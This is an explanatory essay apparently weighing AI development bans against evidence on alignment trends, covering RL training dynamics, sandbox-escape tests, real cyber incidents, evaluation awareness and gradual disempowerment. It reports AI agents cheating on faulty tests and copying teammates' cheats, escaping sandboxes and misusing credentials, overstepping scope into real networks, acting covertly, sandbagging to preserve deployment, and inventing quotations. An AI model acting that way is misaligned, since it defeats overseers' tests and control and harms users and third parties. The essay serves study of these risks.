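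The equation can only describe changes after the fact, though, because it uses the weights that training actually produced. Forecasting requires estimating those weights in advance, and the obvious shortcut is to check whether the trait correlates with high reward. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) proves that this shortcut can give the wrong sign, because a neural network changes more easily in some directions than in others. A trait could correlate with low reward on average and still grow at first. After correcting for this, the researchers predicted the direction of early changes in answer length in all three settings they tested.

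How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for the gain in a behaviour's log-weight, which governs how likely it is, from each batch of training:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

In this rule, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts gains a twentieth as much as an equally rewarding one that appears in 20%. This may be why reward-seeking was weak early in the o3 run, and it gives developers a good reason to look for bad behaviours while they are still rare.

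Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to know which training pressures make misaligned traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures those pressures separately. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

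If 1,000 training attempts are spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets practice from 50 attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can get practice from all 1,000, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the others. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking wins on a single task if it scores better from the start or improves faster, and adding tasks strengthens it as long as it carries over well. *Physics of RL* calls some of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task never helps the reward-seeking approach to it. A reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour useful general skills as well, and it is unclear whether those skills or reward-seeking would gain more.

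### Training that improved behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether selection can spread good habits as well as bad ones. They built realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Behaviour improved on several alignment tests that were not part of the training.

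OpenAI did not publish the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) made their own data for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. The model improved in fields the training had not covered and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a malicious character. But the same method had much weaker effects on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. If so, the method may need better data as models get stronger.

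In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI achieved some of the largest improvements with a more targeted approach, training o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of rules against deceiving people or acting covertly. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These figures may overstate the improvement. Højmark and colleagues note that the training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

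The text used at the beginning of training also affects how misaligned a model becomes. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of documents. Extra documents about AI behaving well reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about AI behaving badly raised it. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. These models are small by current standards, and companies would have to repeat expensive training runs to apply the method to their existing models.

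Developers can also fix the rewards so that they discourage misbehaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers 318 training runs, and its formula accurately predicted how much misbehaviour fell after such a change. This suggests that developers could work out whether a correction will be strong enough before they pay for the run.

Flaws do not always build up from one generation to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers used text about owls to give a model a trait, then trained three separate chains of ten successors on numbers. The share of answers that showed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. The trait had not disappeared, since an untrained model showed it in none of 300 answers. A probe of the trained models' internal activity also still gave a positive reading on every prompt. This training did not reward the trait,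 and a flaw that helped each generation score well might have grown instead.

### Whether capable models fail more systematically

Pessimistic arguments for a ban usually assume that a very capable system would consistently pursue the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption by asking models the same question at least 30 times. They divided the errors into bias, which is systematic error from repeating the same wrong answer, and variance, which is random error from answers that change between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

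The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a range of Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. On every task, the longer a model reasoned or the more steps it took, the more random its errors were. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were still more random in the longer attempts.

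Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions but more random errors on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

But the random share of a model's error can rise while the amount of random error falls. Suppose a small model has an error score of 40, of which 20 is random, and a larger one has a score of 20, of which 14 is random. Incoherence, the random share, rises from 50% to 70%, but random error falls from 20 to 14 and systematic error from 20 to 6. Systematic errors could still be more dangerous than random ones, even if they are rare. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when several copies check each other's work, and combining answers did reduce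 incoherence in the experiments, but copies that share the same wrong aim would all approve the same bad plan.

Getting a science quiz question wrong is also very different from pursuing a hidden goal. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise 87% of the time failed quite consistently, because it had learned a behaviour that training usually rewarded. The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore weaken the claim that capable systems will naturally pursue goals of their own, but they do little to rule out systematic misbehaviour that training has rewarded.

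### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models' behaviour can also change without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, all of which used released models with fixed weights. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass this test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

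Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record but not the sentence.

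Of the agents that could see a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted cheats, which is a cleaner test because he controlled what each agent saw. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated without seeing a cheat, compared with 86% of those that saw one accepted. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, the rates were 17% and 58%.

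Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The record may influence agents by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it. Labeling a cheat "rejected" removes the suggestion that it is allowed, but agents can still see how it was done.

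Vaid tested whether cheating could spread further by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

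Other results were more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the habit did not carry over to the new conversation.

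Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The good result for Claude may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### What the experiments imply for permitted AI

Even a ban on all further training would not stop the kind of cheating that spread in Vaid's networks, because it spread through shared records while the models' weights stayed fixed. Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see one another's graded work, and a regulator could require this test before a company deployed agents in teams. Starting agents afresh between tasks and posting warnings about known faults would also be easy precautions.

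New uses are a separate problem. Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in chats after its safety training but badly as an agent, so a regulator that licensed a model based on chatbot tests would know little about how it would behave with access to a company's files. A ban that froze development might even lead companies to look for new uses for their old models, since they could no longer sell better ones.

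Most of the proposed bans would allow some retraining, and a limit on training operations would hardly affect the kind Betley studied. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of about 500 tokens each takes 6 × 3.2×10^10 × 3×10^6, or about 6×10^17 operations. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, and one H100 could do it in about 20 minutes. A government would have to control who can obtain the weights to prevent this fine-tuning.

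Repairs also take little computing. Training on the few hundred examples that restored GPT-4o's behaviour would take even less than training on the examples that damaged it. A ban on all training would forbid the repair too, and people would have to keep using a flawed model or switch it off. The MIRI draft would allow more repairs, because small training runs need no permission and larger ones can go ahead with approved methods. Inspectors would then have to decide whether a proposed correction removes a bad habit or only teaches the model to recognise when it is probably being graded. For a model like the late o3 checkpoint, that would be hard to tell from behaviour alone.

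## Whether newer models behave better or worse than older ones

Anthropic's newest models break rules much less often than its models from earlier in 2026, at least on the tests it has repeated across several models. OpenAI's record is more mixed, and in September it shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests. Newer models are better at noticing that they may be in a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary use.

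### Leaving the sandbox

AI agents often work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Sandboxes can have flaws that a capable agent may find. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic leaves such flaws on purpose. The agent gets a routine task and no permission to leave the sandbox, but something just outside it, such as a password, would help the agent finish.

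*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes Siren, a test with 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Six Claude models faced the same scenarios without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The worst outcome was "misaligned use", or using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rate for each of the four newest models was between 0.6% and 1.6%.

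Those four models still reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. They therefore misused what they found in roughly 2–8% of the scenarios where they did so.

In another Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The table includes only comparisons in which testers gave each model the same test. The OpenAI figures come from Vaid's experiments on cheating in teams of agents.

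| Behaviour | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Using outside credentials or files (Anthropic's escape test) | Mythos 5: 39% | Sonnet 5.5: 5.1%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Misaligned use of outside material (Siren) | Mythos 5: 25.8%; Mythos 5.1: 12.7% | Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2: 0.6–1.6% |
| Cheating before seeing a teammate cheat (Vaid) | GPT-4.1: 9% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 17% |
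| Cheating after seeing one accepted cheat (Vaid) | GPT-4.1: 86% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 58% |

Anthropic's models improved a lot while becoming more capable. But the improvement covers only a few months, and Anthropic both trained the models and designed the tests. The rates are also a poor guide to how often agents escape in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandboxes and placed something tempting outside them.

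The OpenAI comparison gave mixed results. The newer model was less likely to copy a teammate's cheating but more likely to cheat without an example.

### Better on one test and worse on another

Anthropic's progress looks less steady over a longer period. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin". The rate of destructive actions in its tests had fallen to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. The next model in the line, Mythos 5, was slightly behind Mythos Preview and about level with Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). An automated audit rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low.

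Mythos 5 then behaved badly in a test where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave it internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's audit had given little warning of this.

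Claude models also broke into real computer systems in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test had been set up incorrectly. One incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem predates Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards.

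After these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (Anthropic, *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, 2026). In November it kept the estimate at "low" for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees, but he complains that such judgements ultimately depend on "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the result feels like a new level of risk.

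Some changes are hard to classify as better or worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, as an agent, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. It seems to have become more willing to help in general, which makes it better aligned with its users' intentions but worse for other people when the user is a criminal.

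A lower rate of bad behaviour also does not necessarily mean less danger. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model, probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong. A fall from 25% to 0.8% cuts the rate by a factor of about 31, so the expected harm per task would still rise if the average destructive action became more than 31 times as harmful. Total harm could also rise because people gave the model more work.

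### The model that OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

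This is the clearest recent case of a newer model behaving worse than its developer would accept. It is also somewhat encouraging, because the tests revealed the problem and OpenAI gave up a product as a result.

The decision about which models to release complicates any comparison of released models, because the worst ones may never be released. Suppose a company trains four models, finds that two of them lie more than their predecessors, and releases the other two. Outsiders will see steady improvement even though half of the training runs produced less honest models. The improvement they see reflects both better training and better screening.

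Screening depends on a company's willingness to lose money, which a ban might strengthen by removing the pressure to keep up with competitors. But a ban that permitted every model that existed when it took effect would permit GPT-6.1 Astra. Lawmakers who want to leave existing AI in use would do better to list the models that have passed specified tests and permit only those.

### Three reasons why a rate can fall

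If a new model takes files from outside its sandbox much less often than the old one did, it may be better aligned, meaning it respects limits wherever it finds them. It may instead be better at recognising tests, and behave well mainly when it suspects one. Or its developers may have trained it on situations much like the test, so it has learned to leave passwords alone in a sandbox but not to respect limits in general.

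Training on similar situations probably explains some of the improvement on Siren. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, Anthropic does not fully know why its newer models did better, but thinks that training on respecting boundaries may have helped. Such training may be just what a developer should do after an incident, but a model that has practised with sandboxes may still overstep when the limit is a spending cap, a confidential medical record or an unwritten office rule.

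Test recognition is harder to rule out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without being convinced of it or behaving differently because of it, just as a careful person might wonder whether an odd request was a test and still treat it as genuine.

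Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognition affects what a model does. In its automated audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored at least 6:

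- Opus 5: 32%
- Mythos 5.1: 35%
- Opus 5.5: 36%
- Mythos 5.2: 43%

The essay complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

A simple calculation shows how much test recognition could explain. Suppose a model takes outside files in 39% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognised 92% of the scenarios, its measured rate would be 39% × 0.08, or about 3.1%. That matches Mythos 5.2's score, without any improvement in how the model behaves when it thinks a scenario is real. If it recognised only 43%, its measured rate would be about 22%.

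Anthropic's figures count against the first case, though AISI's 96% makes it conceivable. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score, yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren scenarios and Opus 5.5 in at most 1.6%. The awareness scores come from a different set of tests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but something besides awareness probably changed between the two models.

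### What models do when they suspect a test

Models across the industry seem to be recognising tests more often. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that awareness of tests rose predictably with size among 15 open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It also notes that when researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, the share of cases in which the model showed awareness of a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That increase is too small to explain the much larger fall in covert actions, unless the model often recognised tests without writing that it had.

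In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, one of the researchers says they tried to prevent that increase in awareness of being tested by removing the training examples in which the model mentioned it, but awareness still rose during a very short training run. The speaker expects the same to happen at any company that trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave well in it. Meta's Muse Spark said it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo Research had tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model mentioned Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still acted covertly, and it deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its deployment.

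A false belief about being tested can also be dangerous. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation while it was connected to real computers. A model that thinks it is in an exercise may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic therefore asks it to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and to act as if the consequences may be real. If a model did this reliably, its awareness of tests would hardly matter.

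### Are models becoming aligned with what users want?

Some researchers think companies are largely achieving intent alignment, meaning that models try to do what the people directing them want. The traditional worry was that heavy training on imperfect measures of success would produce AI with aims of its own. Companies have greatly increased such training, yet models seem to have become better at following instructions. These researchers see most of the remaining failures as misunderstandings, in which an agent goes too far because its instructions are ambiguous or because it thinks its user would quietly approve.

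The details of Siren support this. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its limits, every model became 68–96% less likely to reach outside. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23–26 points in five of the six models. The agents often seem to have left the sandbox because they misread how much freedom they had.

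Optimists also expect progress to build on itself, because a well-aligned model can help train and supervise the next one, which can then do the same for its successor.

But clear instructions do not always work. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and asked it to report any such problem. The model still cheated 35% of the time. In another case, from 2025, a user gave ChatGPT a scanned document and asked for quotations that supported a particular point. ChatGPT apparently could not read the document, and it gave him quotations that fitted his request perfectly but that he concluded were invented. Some people called this an ordinary error, since any guess at a missing quotation will resemble what the user asked for. The user thought it was closer to lying, because ChatGPT did not mention that it could not read the file. Cases like this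 also make sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, hard to measure, because testers have to decide whether a wrong but pleasing answer came from that habit or from a lack of information.

### Whether today's good behaviour would last

A pessimist can accept that today's models behave well and still expect superintelligence to be a disaster. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* takes this position, granting that "Claude certainly seems aligned" at the moment.

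1. A language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of people who appear in its training text. Later training picks out one character, a helpful and decent assistant. This works because the text contains plenty of helpful and decent people.
2. The text contains no real superintelligence. A model trained to that level would have to extend the assistant's values to ideas and choices that no human has ever faced.
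3. The training that makes models more capable consists largely of mathematics and programming problems with a reward for correct answers. People don't develop their values that way, so the model's values need not end up where people's own would after long reflection.
4. Human values are complicated, and a future that served only a rough copy of them could lose most of what people care about.

Readers of the essay made some good replies. One pointed out that training would presumably keep strengthening the same motives as models become more capable, so there is no obvious point where a decent assistant would have to guess again what it values. Another noted that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either. Developers could also stop at AI that matches human researchers and use it to work on aligning anything stronger.

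The essay gives a plausible reason why a superintelligent model's values might shift, but it does not establish how far. Step 4 requires either a large shift or that nearly every small shift be ruinous. The optimists have a similar difficulty, because they extend a trend from systems people can still correct to systems people might not be able to correct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on a similar inference. It cites the company's experience with earlier models as one argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation the possibility that a model's tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

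### Evidence that would help to decide

More tests like the existing ones would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect current models to do well on them.

Outside testers could write secret tests that use limits quite unlike a sandbox, and give them to both old and new models. If the newer models did as well on these tests as they do on Siren, training on similar situations would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

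Researchers could also check whether a model's behaviour depends on recognising tests. They have begun to do this by adjusting the internal activity linked to that recognition. Suppressing this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misaligned behaviour more common, so some of its good conduct seems to have depended on recognising tests. In another case, similar adjustments had little effect on misalignment, although they did not eliminate the model's remarks about being tested. If companies published how every new model behaves with and without such adjustments, outsiders would know how much to discount its scores.

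Records of real work would avoid some of these problems. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from its own tests and training. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of them, so finding nothing is reassuring only if the search covered the right transcripts. The result also assumes that Claude honestly reports misconduct by other copies of itself.

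Measuring rare failures requires very large samples. If a model behaves perfectly in 1,700 independent scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/1,700, or 0.18%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million tasks would produce nearly 1,800 failures. This calculation holds only if the tasks resemble the test scenarios.

Accurate predictions would be the most informative evidence about how stronger systems will behave. Before training a much more capable model, a developer could publish a forecast of how often it would deceive users, cheat or overstep its limits, and outside testers could check the result. If forecasts stayed accurate across large jumps in ability, that would be a good reason to trust the trend a little further, while a model that behaved much worse than predicted would support the pessimists. However, nobody could test a forecast about superintelligence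 unless somebody built it.

### When to stop

If models become better aligned as they become more capable, an early ban could leave the world using worse-behaved AI. A ban that took effect when Mythos 5 was Anthropic's newest model would have left people with a model that misused outside material in a quarter of Siren scenarios. A few months later, the newest models did so in about 1% of them. Stopping early is safer if alignment gets worse with capability. If GPT-6.1 Astra's worse behavior had been the start of a trend, people would have been better off keeping its predecessor.

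The Siren results suggest that how developers train a model matters more to its behaviour than how capable it is. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, yet Haiku 5.5 did far better than Mythos 5. That would be surprising if capability were the main cause of good behaviour, but it would make sense if Anthropic had improved its training and applied the new methods to both large and small models.

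If so, stopping early would do less lasting damage, as long as the ban let developers keep correcting their existing models. They could add newer safety training to an older model without making it much more capable. They could also add safeguards around the model, which even a ban on all training would allow because they need no retraining. When Anthropic combined clear rules, a tool for reporting security flaws and an automatic check on each action, misaligned use by Mythos 5 fell from 25.8% of scenarios to 0.1%. Such safeguards work best against problems that somebody has already noticed.

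A halt would give people more time to notice problems. AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic published its analysis 80 days later. By then the company had issued system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If no new models were arriving, testers could study the same few systems for years, and their findings would still apply to the AI people were using.

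## The argument that people could lose influence without superintelligence

Even if the AI that a ban still allowed did everything its owners asked, most people could end up with little say over their future. This could happen if companies and governments replaced people with AI one role at a time, because it was cheaper or faster, until they no longer needed most people for anything. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known argument that this process, called gradual disempowerment, could occur. It requires only AI that is about as good as people at most work, so a ban on superintelligence alone would not stop it.

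People might stay numerous and prosperous while losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from their chance of ever regaining it. It considers people permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
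2. AI can take over these roles, including the ones that involve judgement or company.
3. Each replacement benefits whoever makes it. A firm that keeps its human staff while a rival switches to cheaper AI loses customers, even if both firms would rather live in a world where people have jobs.
4. When people lose their hold on one institution, they find it harder to keep their hold on the others.

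The argument does not need any AI to seek power, or any person to want the outcome.

People may have less influence to lose than the argument's first premise assumes. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. Other scholars dispute how to interpret this result. Even if people have little political influence, they still have some economic influence, because employers have to pay them enough to come to work.

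Replacing people with AI would reduce their economic influence mainly by lowering their wages. If an AI agent can do an accountant's work for $5 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a human accountant much more than that, however good she is. A shortage of chips to run AI agents could keep her wages up for a while, but companies would then buy more chips. People would also matter less as customers as their wages fell. A growing share of production could consist of AI-run firms selling computing power, electricity and machinery to one another.

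The need for human work has also protected culture, though less obviously. A movement that persuaded its followers to stop working or caring for their children used to impoverish them, so it rarely spread far. If AI did the work, such a movement could spread more easily. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and might provide some of their closest companions. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that disputes most of the argument, accepts that culture has been limited in this way and that AI would remove the limit.

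Governments depend on people for money and obedience. Tax inspectors, clerks and soldiers can refuse an order or carry it out badly, which limits what a government can do to the public. AI that assessed taxes, decided benefit claims and flew drones would remove that limit, even if nobody planned to exploit the change.

These systems might reinforce each other until people lose control, without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a company automates its warehouses, and the workers' union loses most of its members. A political party that relied on the union for money stops opposing automation. AI-written news and entertainment, paid for by the companies that are doing well, presents the change as normal. The next government makes automation easier, and more companies lay off their staff.

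### A state that lives on AI profits

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Suppose a country taxes wages and profits at 30%, and AI then replaces most of its workers. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 100 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,400 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 450 |
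| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 7% |

The government is considering a health programme that costs $15 billion and prevents illnesses that would otherwise cut total wages by a tenth. Before AI, the programme protects $60 billion of wages and therefore $18 billion of tax, so it pays for itself. After AI, it protects only $3 billion of tax. The government can afford the programme more easily than before, since its revenue has grown by half, but it no longer has a selfish reason to provide it.

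Workers also lose their ability to bargain. A month-long general strike would now cost the government $2.5 billion in tax on wages, down from at least $15 billion before. If one AI company earned half of all profits, it would pay $210 billion of the $450 billion the government collects, so ministers would worry much more about that company moving abroad than about a strike.

Saudi Arabia and Oman show how people can be disempowered without being poor. Their governments have used oil money to give their citizens a fairly comfortable life but little political power. *Position* wrongly groups them with Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still relies heavily on its workers.

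A tax on AI use would give governments money to support people without jobs. But it would not restore those people's bargaining power, and it would make governments more dependent on AI companies. *Position* argues that governments should pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to care what citizens need.

### Evidence on work

Studies from 2025 found some signs that AI was replacing young workers but no general loss of jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed payroll records for millions of American workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. They controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, but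 other causes could still explain part of the fall because occupations' exposure to AI was not random.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

Both studies mostly cover a time when people used AI to answer questions and draft text, before agents could finish hours of work unaided. The results are therefore a poor guide to how such agents will affect employment, though they suggest that firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

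### Evidence on delegated judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were letting a chatbot make judgements for them. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time.

In the most worrying conversations, Claude confirmed a user's delusions, made moral judgments for someone who had stopped making their own, or made many of a user's personal decisions. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

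Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, and Claude told them what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending them. Other users regretted sending messages Claude had written and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 18,000. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always go back and tell it.

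Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the premise that each replacement benefits those who make it, because a company that trains its chatbot to please people may be training it to take over their decisions. Among conversations that users sent in as feedback, the share that were troubling rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

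The study provides much less evidence about whether people are losing control of society. Someone who lets Claude write her love letters may still vote and run a business. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill need not be disempowering. A sailor who uses GPS can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where he likes. They also think that workers will probably have to compete with people assisted by AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. If the assisted workers win because they are more efficient, but let the AI's values shape what they produce, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still hold the jobs.

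### Evidence on opinion and culture

Chatbots can change political opinions. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, people talked with a chatbot that argued for one candidate in a real election. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposition voters was about 10 points. However, the participants had agreed to talk about politics, and in a real campaign each side would have its own chatbots.

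There is also some evidence that people are starting to talk like AI. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcasts and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", suddenly became more common after its release. A change in vocabulary is harmless, and it is only weak evidence that people's values are changing too. Politicians may be taking more than vocabulary from AI, since Sharma and colleagues cite a report that British MPs seem to use chatbots to help write their speeches.

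### Would owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even total automation would leave some people in charge. AI systems do not own property, so the income that used to go to workers would go to shareholders, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, their owners could make more copies until competition pushed wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax the wages heavily. Shareholders could also have AI invest on their behalf. It concludes that a few people would gain enormous power, which is bad but different from everyone losing it. The author guesses that everyone losing influence despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

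Defenders of the argument reply that owning something is valuable only to the extent that the state is willing to protect it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares or a state pension has nothing to fall back on. Many people also own no shares, and those who do may be unable to buy the best investments. In early 2025, most Americans had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, although Anthropic has since gone public.

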